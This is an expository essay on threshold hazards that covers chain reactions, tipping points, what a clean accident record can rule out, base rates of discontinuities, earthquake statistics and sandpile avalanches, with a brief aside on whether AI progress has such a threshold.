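# Threshold hazards: when a record of small events does not show what comes next

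## What a threshold hazard is and what has to be judged

A threshold hazard is a danger that is absent or self-limiting while some condition stays below a certain value, and becomes self-sustaining or abrupt once the condition passes that value. Uranium in a reactor and infections behave this way, and many scientists suspect that some ocean currents, ice sheets and fish stocks do too. These hazards are hard to judge from experience because a system that will cross its threshold can look, for years beforehand, just like one that never will. People therefore have to judge how much a quiet past should reassure them.

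In a pile of uranium and graphite, a neutron that splits a uranium nucleus releases more neutrons. Some of these split further nuclei, and the rest leak out or end up in material that does not split. Suppose every 100 neutrons lead to 99 in the next generation in one pile, and to 101 in another. Engineers call the ratio between successive generations the multiplication factor, k, so k is 0.99 in the first pile and 1.01 in the second. A visitor could not tell the piles apart, and a few strips of neutron-absorbing metal could account for the difference. If each pile starts with 1,000 neutrons, then after 100 generations the first has about 366 and the second about 2,700. After 1,000 generations, the first has effectively none and the second has about 21 million.

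The first pile to sustain a chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's group built in Chicago in 1942, ran much closer to the threshold than that. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the US government's official account of the bomb project, gives its k as about 1.0006 with all the absorbers out. The builders had added one layer beyond the critical size. Inserting any single strip of cadmium brought k back below one, and when the last strip was a centimetre out from the critical position, the intensity took about four hours to double.

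### The terms

The *control parameter* is the slowly changing condition whose value determines how a system behaves. It might be the number of layers or the position of the absorbing strips for a pile, the harvest rate for a fish stock, and how often people meet or how well the germ has adapted to them for an infection. A *regime* is the kind of behaviour a system shows over a range of the control parameter. In the piles, dying away is one regime and growing is another.

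The *reproduction number* is the average number of new events each event causes. Physicists write it as k for neutrons, and epidemiologists write it as R for infections. A system is subcritical when the number is below one, critical when it equals one and supercritical when it is above one.

An *event record* is the count and size of past accidents, outbreaks or collapses. A reactor logbook with no runaway reactions in it is an event record. A *response measurement* is a measure of how strongly, or for how long, a system reacts to a small disturbance. Engineers can make one without an accident by putting a known neutron source into the same reactor and counting how many neutrons the fuel adds.

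### Why one is the dividing line

If each event causes k more on average, the expected total number of events in a chain started by one event is T = 1 + k + k² + k³ + …. This total consists of the first event plus an average of k further chains, each with the same expected total, so T = 1 + kT, which gives T = 1/(1 − k). The formula holds only when k is below one, because otherwise the terms never shrink and the sum has no limit.

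| k | Expected total from one event | What a disturbance does |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | halves in 1 generation |
| 0.9 | 10 | halves in about 7 generations |
| 0.99 | 100 | halves in about 69 generations |
| 1.01 | no limit | doubles in about 70 generations |

The U.S. Department of Energy's *Nuclear Physics and Reactor Theory* (1993), a training handbook for reactor staff, works through an example with k = 0.6. A burst of 100 neutrons leaves 60 in the next generation, then 36, 22, 13 and eventually none. If a source supplies 100 fresh neutrons every generation, the population levels off at 250, which is 100 times 1/(1 − 0.6).

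The same sum applies to infections. *Evolution and emergence of novel human infections* (Arinaminpathy and McLean, 2009) uses it to compare a germ with R = 0.1, whose outbreaks average just over one case, and a germ with R = 0.9, whose outbreaks average ten. Neither can cause an epidemic as it stands, but the germ with R = 0.9 is far closer to doing so.

As k increases, the average number of events in a chain rises slowly at first and then steeply. Moving k from 0.5 to 0.6 adds half an event to the average chain, while moving it from 0.98 to 0.99 adds fifty. A system whose k creeps towards one therefore becomes much more responsive, and anyone who disturbs it and watches can notice the change. But the arithmetic doesn't require k to approach one gradually. A germ may need several mutations together before any of them helps it spread between people, and in that case R can go from 0.1 to 2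 without taking any value in between.

The figure 1/(1 − k) is an average, and individual chains can be much shorter or longer. Suppose each event independently causes a random number of others, following a Poisson distribution with mean k. Then even at k = 0.99, about 37 per cent of chains stop at the first event, and a few very long ones raise the average to 100.

Chance also matters above the threshold. For a germ with R above one, Arinaminpathy and McLean give the probability that an outbreak from a single case dies out as 1/R. At R = 2, half of all introductions die out. At R = 1.01, about 99 in 100 do, although the expected total is already unbounded. We should therefore expect a short run of failed outbreaks both just below the threshold and just above it. Nuclear piles are more predictable because they contain so many neutrons that their behavior stays close to the average.

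Growth is unbounded only in the arithmetic. Real growth stops eventually, because a germ runs short of people to infect or rising heat in a reactor lowers k, but it may not stop before the harm is done. Growth is faster the further k is above one, and the pile at 1.01 is more dangerous than its doubling in 70 generations suggests. Fermi's pile was slow because a small fraction of neutrons, about 0.65 per cent for uranium-235, emerge seconds or longer after the fission that produced them, and the chain reaction could not grow without them. At k = 1.01 the excess is larger than that fraction, so the reaction can grow without the delayed neutrons. According to the U.S. Department of Energy, the power of a reactor in this condition could rise by several thousand per cent in less than a second.

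### When a stable state disappears

Other thresholds are values of a control parameter at which a system's steady state ceases to exist, with no chain of events involved. Lakes, fish stocks and ocean circulations can have such thresholds.

A ball at the bottom of a valley rolls back after a small push. If a slow change in the control parameter flattens the valley floor and lowers the lip on one side towards it, the ball stays in roughly the same place but takes longer to settle after each push. Eventually the floor and lip meet, the hollow disappears, and the ball rolls away to lower ground. Mathematicians call the value of the control parameter at which this happens a *bifurcation*, a term for any value at which a stable state appears, disappears or loses its stability. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (Hastings, Petrovskii and colleagues, 2026) describes the most studied kind,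 in which the stable state merges with an unstable one. In the valley, the floor is the stable state and the lip is the unstable one, since a ball balanced there rolls off at the slightest touch.

One short equation contains all of this. Let x be the state of the system and μ the control parameter, and let x change at the rate −(x² + μ). While μ is negative there are two resting points, a stable one at x = √(−μ) and an unstable one at x = −√(−μ). After a small push away from the stable point, the system returns at a rate of 2√(−μ):

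- at μ = −1 the rate is 2
- at μ = −0.25 it is 1
- at μ = −0.01 it is 0.2
- at μ = 0 it is zero, and the two resting points have become one.

Once μ passes zero, the ball has nowhere to rest. The height of the lip above the valley floor shrinks even faster, by a factor of 1,000 between μ = −1 and μ = −0.01, so a very small knock can send the ball over when μ is close to zero.

The slowing return is useful as a warning. Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues (2009) write in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* that the state of a system may change little before it tips, so a person who watches only the state can miss what is coming. But recovery from small disturbances must slow down in any continuous model that approaches a bifurcation of this sort, and the test disturbances can be too small to push the system over. Similarly, a disturbance in a chain reaction takes longer and longer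 to fade as k nears one, as the last column of the table shows.

The chain reaction dies down once k is back below one, but a ball that has rolled into another valley may stay there even after the old valley has reappeared.

A ball can leave a valley that still exists if a run of random jolts or a single large shock carries it over the edge. The ground can also shift so fast that the ball ends up outside the valley before it can follow. Hastings and colleagues count all of these as tipping, and none of them requires the control parameter to reach the bifurcation. Some systems respond very steeply over a narrow range of conditions without any bifurcation, which can look much the same to the people affected.

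### The claim and its two readings

The claim to examine is that no record of smaller events foreshadows the new regime. People make this claim about several hazards, including AI. For example, *Will there be warning shots?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a system a tenth of the way to superintelligence would not do a tenth of the damage. The claim has two readings, one much stronger than the other.

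The weaker reading, that accident counts carry no information about the threshold, is easy to believe. A pile that has spent ten years at k = 0.5 and one that has spent them at k = 0.99 have both logged zero runaway reactions, so the log gives the second pile's operator no more reason to worry than the first's.

Accident counts can be worthless as a warning while other measurements still give one, as the same two piles show. A neutron added to the pile at 0.5 leads to a total of 2 on average, and one added to the pile at 0.99 leads to 100. Anyone with a neutron counter can measure that difference before any accident. Showing that accident counts are worthless for some hazard therefore does not establish the stronger reading, on which nothing observable gives warning, including the sizes of small events and the speed of recovery from a nudge. That reading needs its own test for each hazard.

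It may well pass that test in some cases. If the reproduction number jumps, there is no approach to measure. If a shock throws the system out of a valley that is still deep, the system may have been recovering quickly beforehand. *Ruelle–Pollicott Theory for Metastable Systems* (2026), a mathematical treatment of tipping, notes that systems can shift with no detectable warning, and that warnings can appear with no tipping afterwards. In *Predicting tipping points*, Lohmann (2026) describes human-caused climate tipping as a "zero-shot" prediction problem because there are no earlier events of the kind on which to check a warning method, so the theory behind the method has to be very strong before anyone relies on it.

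The two sorts of evidence can also overlap. A list of outbreaks that died out is an event record, but each outbreak also shows how the population responded to one imported case. An average outbreak size of ten cases suggests an R of about 0.9. That estimate can't be made from a list that gives only the number of full epidemics, so it is worth checking what was recorded before dismissing a record as useless.

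If the stronger reading were true of every hazard, no observation could count for or against a suspected threshold, and people could argue about it only from theory. If that reading is false for a given hazard, a quiet record is still poor reassurance, but someone can take a better measurement.

The checks are in rough order of effort. The first is to calculate what a clean record can rule out. The next two are whether small and large events come from one process and whether the record tracks the danger at all. The fourth is to look for something measurable before the threshold is crossed, as people have tried to do for nuclear criticality, for infections that have so far died out, and for the climate and ecosystems. Where no event has ever occurred, the next check is whether theory can locate the threshold. The final check is whether anyone could undo a crossing. AI comes after the other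 cases because people still dispute whether it has a real threshold, such as a point at which AI-assisted AI research could sustain its own acceleration.

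## What a clean record can and cannot rule out

Suppose an operation has run 90 times without an accident. The oldest formula for estimating the risk of the next run from that record is the rule of succession, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out in 1774. Under this rule, after n successes and no failures, the probability that the next trial succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After 90 clean runs, that probability is 91/92, which leaves a 1.1 per cent risk of failure on the next run.

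Laplace assumed that every trial succeeds with the same unknown probability θ, and that all values of θ between 0 and 1 were equally likely before any trials. A run of n successes has probability θⁿ, so a clean run makes high values of θ more likely and low values less likely. The new average of θ is ∫θⁿ⁺¹dθ divided by ∫θⁿdθ, which is (n + 1)/(n + 2). As an example, Laplace counted 1,826,213 days in 5,000 years of history and offered odds of 1,826,214 to 1 that the sun would rise tomorrow. *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens* (Martin, Prim and colleagues, 2026) quotes his caveat that anyone who understood what governs days and seasons should be far more confident than that.

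A clean record supports long forecasts much less well than short ones. Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau (2023), in *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession*, give the probability that the next m trials all succeed, after n successes and no failures, as (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). After 90 clean runs, the chance that the next 91 are also clean is only one half. So even where the rule applies, a clean record gives little reason to expect a much longer clean run.

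### When the conditions drift

The rule applies only if the trials are *exchangeable*, meaning that reordering any sequence of outcomes does not change its probability. Tosses of a bent coin are exchangeable. The statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that anyone who regards an endless series of trials as exchangeable must reason as if each trial had the same fixed, unknown chance of success.

The years of a person's life are not exchangeable trials. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) repeats an old example in which Laplace's rule of succession gives a ten-year-old an 11/12 chance of living another year and an eighty-year-old man an 81/82 chance. Each year survived counts as another success, even though it also leaves the man older and frailer.

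A drifting control parameter has the same effect. Workers building a uranium pile may have added 90 layers without incident, but each layer raised k, so every quiet entry in their log comes from a smaller pile than the one they are about to build. A runaway reaction could plausibly follow those 90 quiet layers, but not precede them. Changing the statistical method doesn't help. Martin and colleagues offer a replacement for Laplace's rule that needs no prior assumption about θ and gives similar estimates, but it also assumes the experiment stays the same from one trial to the next.

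Exchangeability also means that a success can never raise the estimated risk of the next trial. If all the trials share one θ, each success shifts weight towards higher values of θ, whatever the starting weights, so the estimated risk falls or stays level. Someone who applies Laplace's rule to a drifting system has therefore ruled out, before looking at any data, the possibility that a string of safe steps is bringing the danger nearer.

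### Two hypotheses that fit the same past

By Bayes' theorem, the odds between two hypotheses after some evidence equal the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. Suppose the control parameter has moved safely from 0 to 90. One person thinks there is a threshold at 95, and another thinks there is no threshold. Both were certain that nothing would happen at 90 or below, so the likelihood ratio is 1. If the odds on the threshold at 95 were 1 to 4 before, they are still 1 to 4, and another thousand quiet days at 90 or below won't change them.

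Martin and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Karl Popper. Suppose one hypothesis is that all swans are white, and another is that all swans are black except in Raleigh, North Carolina, where they are white. If every observer works in Raleigh, no number of white swans can favour either hypothesis over the other. Popper thought this result defeated any attempt to use probability to justify learning from experience. Other philosophers have disputed that larger conclusion, but the arithmetic holds either way. Similarly, for a threshold hazard, events within the range already covered cannot favour either of two hypotheses that differ only outside that range.

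The argument does not reach as far as people sometimes take it. Thresholds at 30 or 60 predicted an event that never came, so a quiet past does count against them. Suppose someone starts with a 50 per cent belief that there is no threshold and spreads the other 50 per cent evenly over locations from 0 to 100. The safe passage to 90 has these effects:

| Hypothesis | Before | After reaching 90 safely |
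|---|---|---|
| No threshold | 50% | 90.9% |
| Threshold between 0 and 90 | 45% | 0% |
| Threshold between 90 and 100 | 5% | 9.1% |

The clean record has lowered the probability that a threshold exists from 50 per cent to about 9 per cent, but the odds of a threshold just ahead against no threshold are still 1 to 10. The record would be uninformative about whether a threshold exists only if we had already assumed that any threshold lay beyond the range it covers.

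In 1932 the British scientist J. B. S. Haldane did a similar calculation for trials under fixed conditions. He put half his initial belief on there never being an exception and half on Laplace's spread of possible values of θ. Wagenmakers and colleagues, who corrected a slip in his algebra, show that after n clean trials the chance of an exception on the next one is 1/(n + 2)². For 90 trials that is about 1 in 8,500, compared with Laplace's 1 in 92. The lower figure is justified when the alternative to "never" is a steady failure rate, because most failure rates would have produced a failure long before the ninetieth trial. But a threshold at 95 would have produced no failures in the first 90 trials, so the clean record is no reason to doubt that such a threshold exists.

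### Where the threshold might be

If there is a threshold, the record rules out every location up to 90 and leaves the relative weights of the rest unchanged. The risk of the step from 90 to 91 therefore depends on the prior, which is the spread of probability over locations that a person held before the first step.

With a uniform prior from 0 to 100, the probability is now spread evenly between 90 and 100. A step of 1 covers a tenth of that range, so the risk is 10 per cent.

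With a power-law prior of exponent 1 on the threshold's location, the probability that the threshold lies beyond a point s is proportional to 1/s. Once 90 has proved safe, the chance of reaching 91 safely is 90/91, so the risk of crossing the threshold in that step is 1/91, or about 1.1 per cent.

| Safe so far up to | Risk of the next step of 1, uniform prior | Risk of the next step of 1, power-law prior |
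|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1% | 9.1% |
| 50 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 90 | 10% | 1.1% |
| 98 | 50% | 1.0% |

The *hazard rate* is the probability of crossing the threshold in the next small stretch, given safe passage so far. For the uniform prior it is 1/(100 − s), which rises as s approaches 100, and for the power law it is 1/s, which keeps falling. Two people holding these priors would agree almost exactly on the risk at s = 50, but with each safe step after that, the one with the uniform prior should become more worried and the other less. An exponential prior has a constant hazard rate, so a safe step should not change how worried its holder is.

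The power-law figure is close to Laplace's 1.1 per cent for a mathematical reason. If all values of θ are equally likely, the chance of surviving n trials is ∫θⁿdθ = 1/(n + 1). A threshold whose probability of lying beyond s is 1/(s + 1) gives the same chance of survival at every whole step. Using Laplace's rule on a drifting parameter therefore requires assuming this particular distribution for the threshold, and few people who quote the rule could say why they assume it.

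The same objection applies to the uniform prior. Its 10 per cent risk for the next step comes entirely from confidence that the threshold lies below 100. If someone is only half sure of that, they might give the other half of their belief to a uniform prior from 0 to 1,000. The probability of reaching 90 safely was 10 per cent on the shorter range and 91 per cent on the longer one, so the safe record makes the longer range about nine times as likely as the shorter one. The risk of the next step drops to 1.1 per cent. To conclude that the hazard is rising, a person therefore needs an independent reason to think the threshold can't be much further off, such as a calculation of critical mass or a measurement of how the system responds. People who don't know even the rough scale of the threshold have beliefs closer to the power law. For them, a long safe record is mildly reassuring about the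 next small step, but they should still expect only an even chance of getting from 90 to 180.

### When the effect comes late

All of this assumes that a crossing is visible at once. Liski and Salanié (2026) drop that assumption in *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*. In their model, a planner raises a stock, such as greenhouse gas in the air, and passing an unknown level triggers a catastrophe after a random delay. Until the catastrophe arrives, the planner can't tell whether it has been triggered. Their motivating case is the Greenland ice sheet, where warming may already have passed the point at which melting accelerates without anyone being able to tell.

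They call the probability that past steps have already triggered the catastrophe, given that nothing has happened yet, the *legacy of the past*. It can be large. Suppose the prior is again uniform from 0 to 100, the parameter climbs by 1 a year, and the delay is exponentially distributed with a mean of 20 years. If nothing has happened by the time the parameter reaches 90, the probability that it has already crossed the threshold is about 66 per cent. If the parameter climbed by 1 every ten years instead, that probability would be about 17 per cent. If it climbs at the faster speed and then stays at 90 for another 60 quiet years, the probability falls to about 9 per cent.

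A clean record does not rule out a slow-acting hazard even within the range already covered, especially in the part covered most recently. A quiet period in which nobody extends that range is stronger evidence of safety than an equally long one of rapid change, although a list of accidents would look the same for both.

### How far to step

Economists have asked what someone should do when the only way to learn about a threshold is to move towards it. In Liski and Salanié's account of the version without delays, a further step is worth taking only while its gain exceeds the hazard rate times the damage from crossing. Someone at 90 with the uniform prior should refuse a step of 1 unless the gain is at least a tenth of the damage. With the power-law prior, the gain need only be about a hundredth of the damage. Tsur and Zemel showed in 1994 that it is then best to stay put over a range of positions,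 because the present level has proved safe but the next one might not be.

Lemoine and Traeger (2014), in *Watch Your Step*, put a learner of this kind into a numerical model of the climate and the economy. A policymaker sets a carbon tax, knowing that warming could cause an abrupt and irreversible shift, and learns in each period from the climate's response whether warming has passed the threshold. The prior is uniform, so every temperature within a range is equally likely to be the threshold. The possibility of tipping lowered the best peak temperature by up to 0.5°C and raised the best carbon tax, by more as time went on. The growing effect on the tax fits the uniform prior, because each further fraction of a degree covers a larger share of the range that remains.

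Small steps alone provide less safety than they seem to. Under the uniform prior, going from 90 to 95 in one move carries a 50 per cent risk. Going there in five steps of 1 carries risks of 10, 11, 12.5, 14 and 17 per cent, which also combine to 50. Each safe step shows only that the new position is safe, not how close the threshold is. Choosing a nearer destination lowers the risk, but if crossing is equally disastrous however far one overshoots, a planner who is going to 95 anyway gains nothing by dividing up the move.

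Small steps are worth taking if a crossing can be undone. Groeneveld, Springborn and Costello (2014), in *Repeated Experimentation to Learn About a Flow-Pollutant Threshold*, studied a pollutant that causes damage once its flow exceeds a fixed, unknown level, where the manager can repair the damage at a cost. Crossing the threshold causes harm but also shows the manager that it lies below the level just tried. In their calculations, a manager following the best plan can cross the same threshold several times before experimenting stops. The best amount of experimentation shrinks as the manager discounts the future more heavily, because the benefit of knowing where the threshold lies comes later. As repairs become more expensive, the best amount can rise over some range of costs and fall over another.

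The advice changes again when damage comes some time after the threshold is crossed. Planners with the same record may then need to act differently, depending on how much retreating would reduce the damage. Liski and Salanié find that if it would reduce the damage substantially, a planner who may already have crossed should pull back and wait. As time passes without damage, the planner can grow more confident and may later return to the old level or exceed it. If retreating would reduce the damage very little, a planner who fears having already crossed does best to carry on and take the benefits while they last, which Liski and Salanié call fatalism.

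None of these planners can measure how near the threshold is. Small steps would be much more useful if a planner measured the response to a test disturbance at every stop and halted when that response began to grow.

### How often thresholds turn up

The calculations above also need a starting probability that a threshold exists. One way to estimate it is to count how often thresholds have appeared elsewhere.

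In 2020 a group of ecologists published an analysis of 4,601 measured effects of environmental change, drawn from existing meta-analyses and sorted into 36 sets. The effects came from field experiments and observations of pressures such as warming, fertiliser, fishing and habitat loss. For each set, the ecologists asked whether the ecosystem's response changed as the pressure grew, whether the spread of responses changed suddenly at some level of pressure, and whether the responses fell into two clusters, as they should if the system has two alternative states.

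The response changed with pressure in 23 of the 36 sets. The spread changed significantly in eight, but in two of those it shrank and in three it widened only at the most extreme pressure. The other three looked like thresholds: land-use change and mammal numbers, warming and corals, and fertiliser and microbial respiration. No set showed two clusters. Responses usually increased gradually with wide scatter, and some were large even under the weakest pressures, so staying below a threshold may not prevent a large response.

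How much these negative results should count depends on whether the tests could have detected a real threshold. The researchers checked this by running the tests on simulated data. The tests worked on clean data, but with moderate noise, the test for two clusters lost nearly all its power, and the test for a change in spread weakened quickly unless every simulated system had its threshold in the same place. In a reply the following year, four other ecologists argued that pooling lakes, forests and reefs with thresholds at different levels will produce a smooth curve that hides the thresholds, and that studies of individual ecosystems have documented many sudden shifts.

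A negative result from such a weak test is only slight evidence against a threshold. Suppose the test detects a real threshold one time in five and gives a false alarm one time in twenty. A negative result then multiplies the odds that a threshold exists by a likelihood ratio of 0.80/0.95, or about 0.84, so a person who began at even odds should end at a probability of 46 per cent. The ecologists who ran the search have a better case when they argue that managers can't count on finding a threshold in data of this kind and should not build a policy on knowing where it is.

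The AI forecasting group AI Impacts looked for sudden jumps in 38 historical technological trends, from the height of buildings to the speed of messages across the Atlantic, in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020). The researchers measured each jump by how many years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate. They called a jump substantial at ten years and large at a hundred, and robust if it clearly broke with a well-established trend.

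They found 88 substantial jumps, of which 39 were large and 14 were both large and robust. Ten events produced those 14. Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32 per cent, had at least one large and robust jump. Nuclear weapons delivered about 7,000 years' worth of progress in the energy released per unit weight of explosive. The ratings of chess programs from 1984 to 2018 contained no substantial jump.

AI Impacts treats the 32 per cent as a loose upper bound, because its researchers looked for trends likely to contain jumps. (Studies of early-warning signals have a related problem when they pick systems already known to have tipped.) *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a post on the forum LessWrong, separately found big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies. Its author guesses that a third of these, or 8 per cent of the 50, would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard.

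The count also depends heavily on what one measures. Large jumps appeared in 11 of 16 trends in a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, but in none of the six trends closer to a product's main purpose, such as cotton ginned per person per day. The choice of curve matters too. The tonnage of the Royal Navy's biggest ships jumped eleven times between 1637 and 1876 when judged against linear or exponential growth, but never when judged against a hyperbolic curve.

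A jump in a trend also differs from a threshold hazard. The Great Eastern, a steamship far larger than any before it, was around 400 years ahead of the previous trend in ship size, but this shows only that someone decided to build a very big ship. A pile of uranium can go critical even if it grows by one ordinary layer at a time.

### What a base rate can contribute

We can work out how these counts affect a new case by changing only the starting probability that a threshold exists in the earlier example. In that example, the parameter has gone safely from 0 to 90, and the threshold, if one exists, is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 100.

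| Starting probability that a threshold exists | Risk of the step from 90 to 91 |
|---|---|
| 8% | 0.09% |
| 32% | 0.45% |
| 50% | 0.9% |
| 100% | 10% |

The estimated risk changes about fivefold depending on which of the two technology counts is used, and treating a threshold as certain makes it more than twenty times what the higher count gives. A base rate is therefore a reasonable starting point when nobody can name a mechanism that would produce a threshold, and it is a reason not to treat a threshold as either certain or impossible. However, it gives no information about where the threshold would be, and the choice between the uniform and power-law priors mattered just as much. The base rate hardly matters once there is good evidence of a mechanism. For example, engineers stacking uranium can calculate the size at which the pile goes critical, so they don't need to know what share of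 technologies jumped.

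## Whether small and large events come from one process

The calculations so far used only whether disaster followed each step. Many records also contain small events, such as tremors, minor outbreaks or brief surges of neutrons. Their sizes can help predict how often large events will happen, provided that one process produces both and its conditions hold steady.

### A pile that stays at its critical point

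The standard example of such a process is a toy sandpile. Bak, Tang and Wiesenfeld (1987), in *Self-Organized Criticality*, simulated it to show that a system can reach its critical point without anyone adjusting a control parameter. Dhar, in *Studying Self-Organized Criticality with Exactly Solved Models*, works through a version on a grid whose squares can each hold up to four grains:

1. Add one grain to a square chosen at random.
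2. If that square now holds more than four grains, topple it by moving one grain to each of its four neighbours. Any grain that goes over the edge of the grid leaves the pile.
3. Topple any square that this has overloaded, and continue until no square holds more than four.
4. Record the number of topplings as the size of the avalanche, then add the next grain.

In Dhar's example, the new grain lands on the third square of the second row.

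| Row | Before the grain | After the avalanche |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 2 4 3 | 4 3 2 1 |
| 2 | 2 3 4 4 | 2 4 3 2 |
| 3 | 4 1 2 2 | 4 1 3 3 |
| 4 | 3 1 3 4 | 3 1 3 4 |

The square now holds five grains and topples. The squares above it and to its right each already held four, so they topple too, and together they overload the top right-hand corner. The avalanche stops after four topplings. One grain went in and four went over the edge, so the pile has three fewer grains than before.

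The control parameter is the average number of grains per square, and the avalanches regulate it. While the average is low, most avalanches die out before they reach the edge, so grains accumulate until the average is high enough for avalanches to reach the edge often and shed grains. Watkins, Pruessner and colleagues (2015), in *25 Years of Self-Organized Criticality*, describe this feedback and give the average for a large pile, which works out at 3.125 grains per square under Dhar's rules. Many squares are therefore some way from toppling, and a new grain may cause no avalanche or start one that crosses the whole grid. *Self-organized criticality* is this tendency of some driven systems to hold themselves at the critical point. It requires grains to arrive slowly enough that each avalanche finishes before the next one starts.

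Avalanche sizes in such a pile follow a *power law*: the number of avalanches of size s is proportional to s^(−τ), where τ is a fixed exponent. Bak and colleagues found τ to be about 0.98 on a grid of 50 by 50. *Bak-Tang-Wiesenfeld model for various topologies and ranges of interaction* (2026) puts it at about 1.21 for every grid and neighbourhood its simulations covered. (According to *Feedback Mechanisms for Self-Organization to the Edge of a Phase Transition* (2020), a review of the theory, the original rules don't quite give a single clean exponent, but versions with some randomness in the toppling do.)

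With τ at 1.2, the number of avalanches larger than s falls as s^(−0.2). Avalanches of more than 1,000 topplings are about 63 per cent as common as those of more than 100, and those of more than 10,000 are about 63 per cent as common as those of more than 1,000. This pattern breaks down only when avalanches become about as large as the grid allows. The counts of small avalanches show roughly how often big ones happen, but not which grain will start the next big one.

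### From small earthquakes to large ones

Under the Gutenberg–Richter law, earthquakes become about ten times rarer with each one-unit increase in magnitude. *Time window to constrain the corner value of the global seismic-moment distribution* (Corral and Serra, 2019) restates the law in terms of seismic moment, a physical measure of an earthquake's size. The number of earthquakes above a given moment is roughly proportional to that moment to the power −0.67. A one-unit increase in magnitude multiplies the moment by about 32, which divides the number of earthquakes by 32 to the power 0.67, or about 10.

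The US Geological Survey (USGS 2016) estimates that about 14,500 earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more usually occur each year. Dividing by ten for each step up in magnitude gives the predictions below. The last column shows the average of the yearly counts in Infoplease's *Recent Earthquakes Worldwide*.

| Magnitude at least | Predicted per year | Recorded per year, 2000–2010 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,450 | 1,728 |
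| 6 | 145 | 161 |
| 7 | 14.5 | 15.2 |
| 8 | 1.45 | 1.2 |

A record of small events can foreshadow large ones by indicating how often they occur. An estimate based on a count of mostly minor earthquakes comes within about 25% of the correct rate for earthquakes with a million times the seismic moment.

The same arithmetic gives a magnitude 9 about every seven years and a magnitude 10 about every 69. The second figure is wrong because the size of an earthquake depends on the length of the fault that breaks, and USGS says that no known fault is long enough for a magnitude 10. The largest earthquake on record, in Chile in 1960, reached 9.5. Corral and Serra point out that the law must fail above some magnitude, because otherwise the average seismic moment would be infinite.

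The earthquake record gives little information about the magnitude at which the simple law stops holding. Corral and Serra used a catalogue covering 35.5 years, in which the law predicts about five earthquakes of magnitude 9 or more. Only two occurred, but if the law held, chance would still produce two or fewer about one time in nine. In one common version of the law, their estimate of the *corner magnitude*, above which large earthquakes become rarer than the simple law predicts, ranges from 8.6 to 10.2. If there were a sharp limit at 9.5, scientists would need records up to about 2042 to place it between 9.1 and 9.5.

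A short local record can be badly misleading. *Long- and Short-Term Earthquake Forecasts during the Tohoku Sequence* (2012) covers the part of Japan struck by the March 2011 earthquake. The largest earthquake there between 1977 and 2010 had a magnitude of about 7.7, and a statistical fit to the record put the corner magnitude at 7.8. Another estimate put it at 9.3, based on the principle that earthquakes must eventually release the strain that moving plates build up. The 2011 earthquake had a magnitude of about 9.1. Adding it to the record raised the statistical estimate to almost 11, so the estimate based on strain was much better both before and after the event.

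### One process on both sides of a threshold

The sandpile and a threshold hazard can both be treated as branching processes, in which each event causes a random number of others. Zapperi, Lauritsen and Stanley use a version in *Self-Organized Branching Processes* where an event causes two more with probability p and otherwise none, so the reproduction number k is 2p.

When k is below one, the share of chains of size s is roughly proportional to s^(−3/2) × e^(−s/c). The first factor is a power law, and the second makes chains much larger than the cut-off c extremely rare. Zapperi and colleagues give c = −2/ln[4p(1 − p)]. Since 4p(1 − p) equals 1 − (1 − k)², c is close to 2/(1 − k)² when k is near one.

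| k | Cut-off size | Chains above 100 events | Chains above 1,000 events | Chains that never end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | about 200 | 1.8% | about 1 in 70,000 | none |
| 0.99 | about 20,000 | 7.1% | 1.7% | none |
| 1.01 | about 20,000 for chains that end | 8.9% | 3.6% | 2.0% |

If an analyst fits this formula to thousands of chains at k = 0.9 and k then rises to 0.99, the fit will understate the frequency of chains above 1,000 events by a factor of more than 1,000. The smallest chains change little, since the share that stop at the first event falls only from 55 to 50.5 per cent. If the same number of chains start each year, counting them will not reveal the change at all. But the cut-off grows a hundredfold, and an analyst who compares the largest chains from earlier and later years may see it growing before k reaches one.

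Above one there is a new kind of event, the chain that continues until something outside the process stops it. No fit to the completed chains includes it. In this model the problem is especially clear, because k = 0.99 means p = 0.495, k = 1.01 means p = 0.505, and 4p(1 − p) is the same for both. The chains that end have exactly the same distribution of sizes in the two cases, so their sizes can't show which side of the threshold the system is on. About 2 per cent of chains at k = 1.01 never end, and a record of 35 chains has an even chance of containing none of them. (Arinaminpathy and McLean's formula gives about 1 per cent for a germ with the same R because it assumes more variation between cases.)

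*Sandpile avalanches in two dimensions are finite* (2026) proves that avalanches in the toy sandpile model stop even on an infinite grid.

Zapperi and colleagues also made their branching process self-organized. They limited the number of generations, which has the same role as the edge of the grid. After each chain that died out before the limit, p rose slightly, and after one that reached it, p usually fell. Whether p started high or low, it settled close to one half, and the distribution of chain sizes followed s^(−3/2). In a threshold hazard, p changes for other reasons, such as workers adding another layer of uranium or a germ mutating, so the sizes of past chains reflect conditions that may no longer hold.

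### Dragon kings

A separate class of very large events can exist even when the small events follow a perfect power law, as in real sand. In the toy model, every grain must eventually leave over the edge, so the average number of topplings per added grain has to grow with the width of the grid. Dhar points out that a power law can produce a high average, but so can many small avalanches and an occasional enormous one. Piles of roughly round grains behave in the second way. Their slope builds up until it is a couple of degrees steeper than the angle at which sliding stops, and then much of the pile slides at once. These large slides come at nearly regular intervals. Piles of long-grain rice, however, produce avalanches of all sizes.

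*Feedback Mechanisms for Self-Organization to the Edge of a Phase Transition* describes a model of such piles in which movement makes further movement easier. Its small avalanches follow s^(−3/2), as in the critical branching process, but large avalanches also sweep across the whole system almost periodically. An analyst who had recorded only the small avalanches would find that they fit the power law very well, but could not tell from that fit that the large ones existed.

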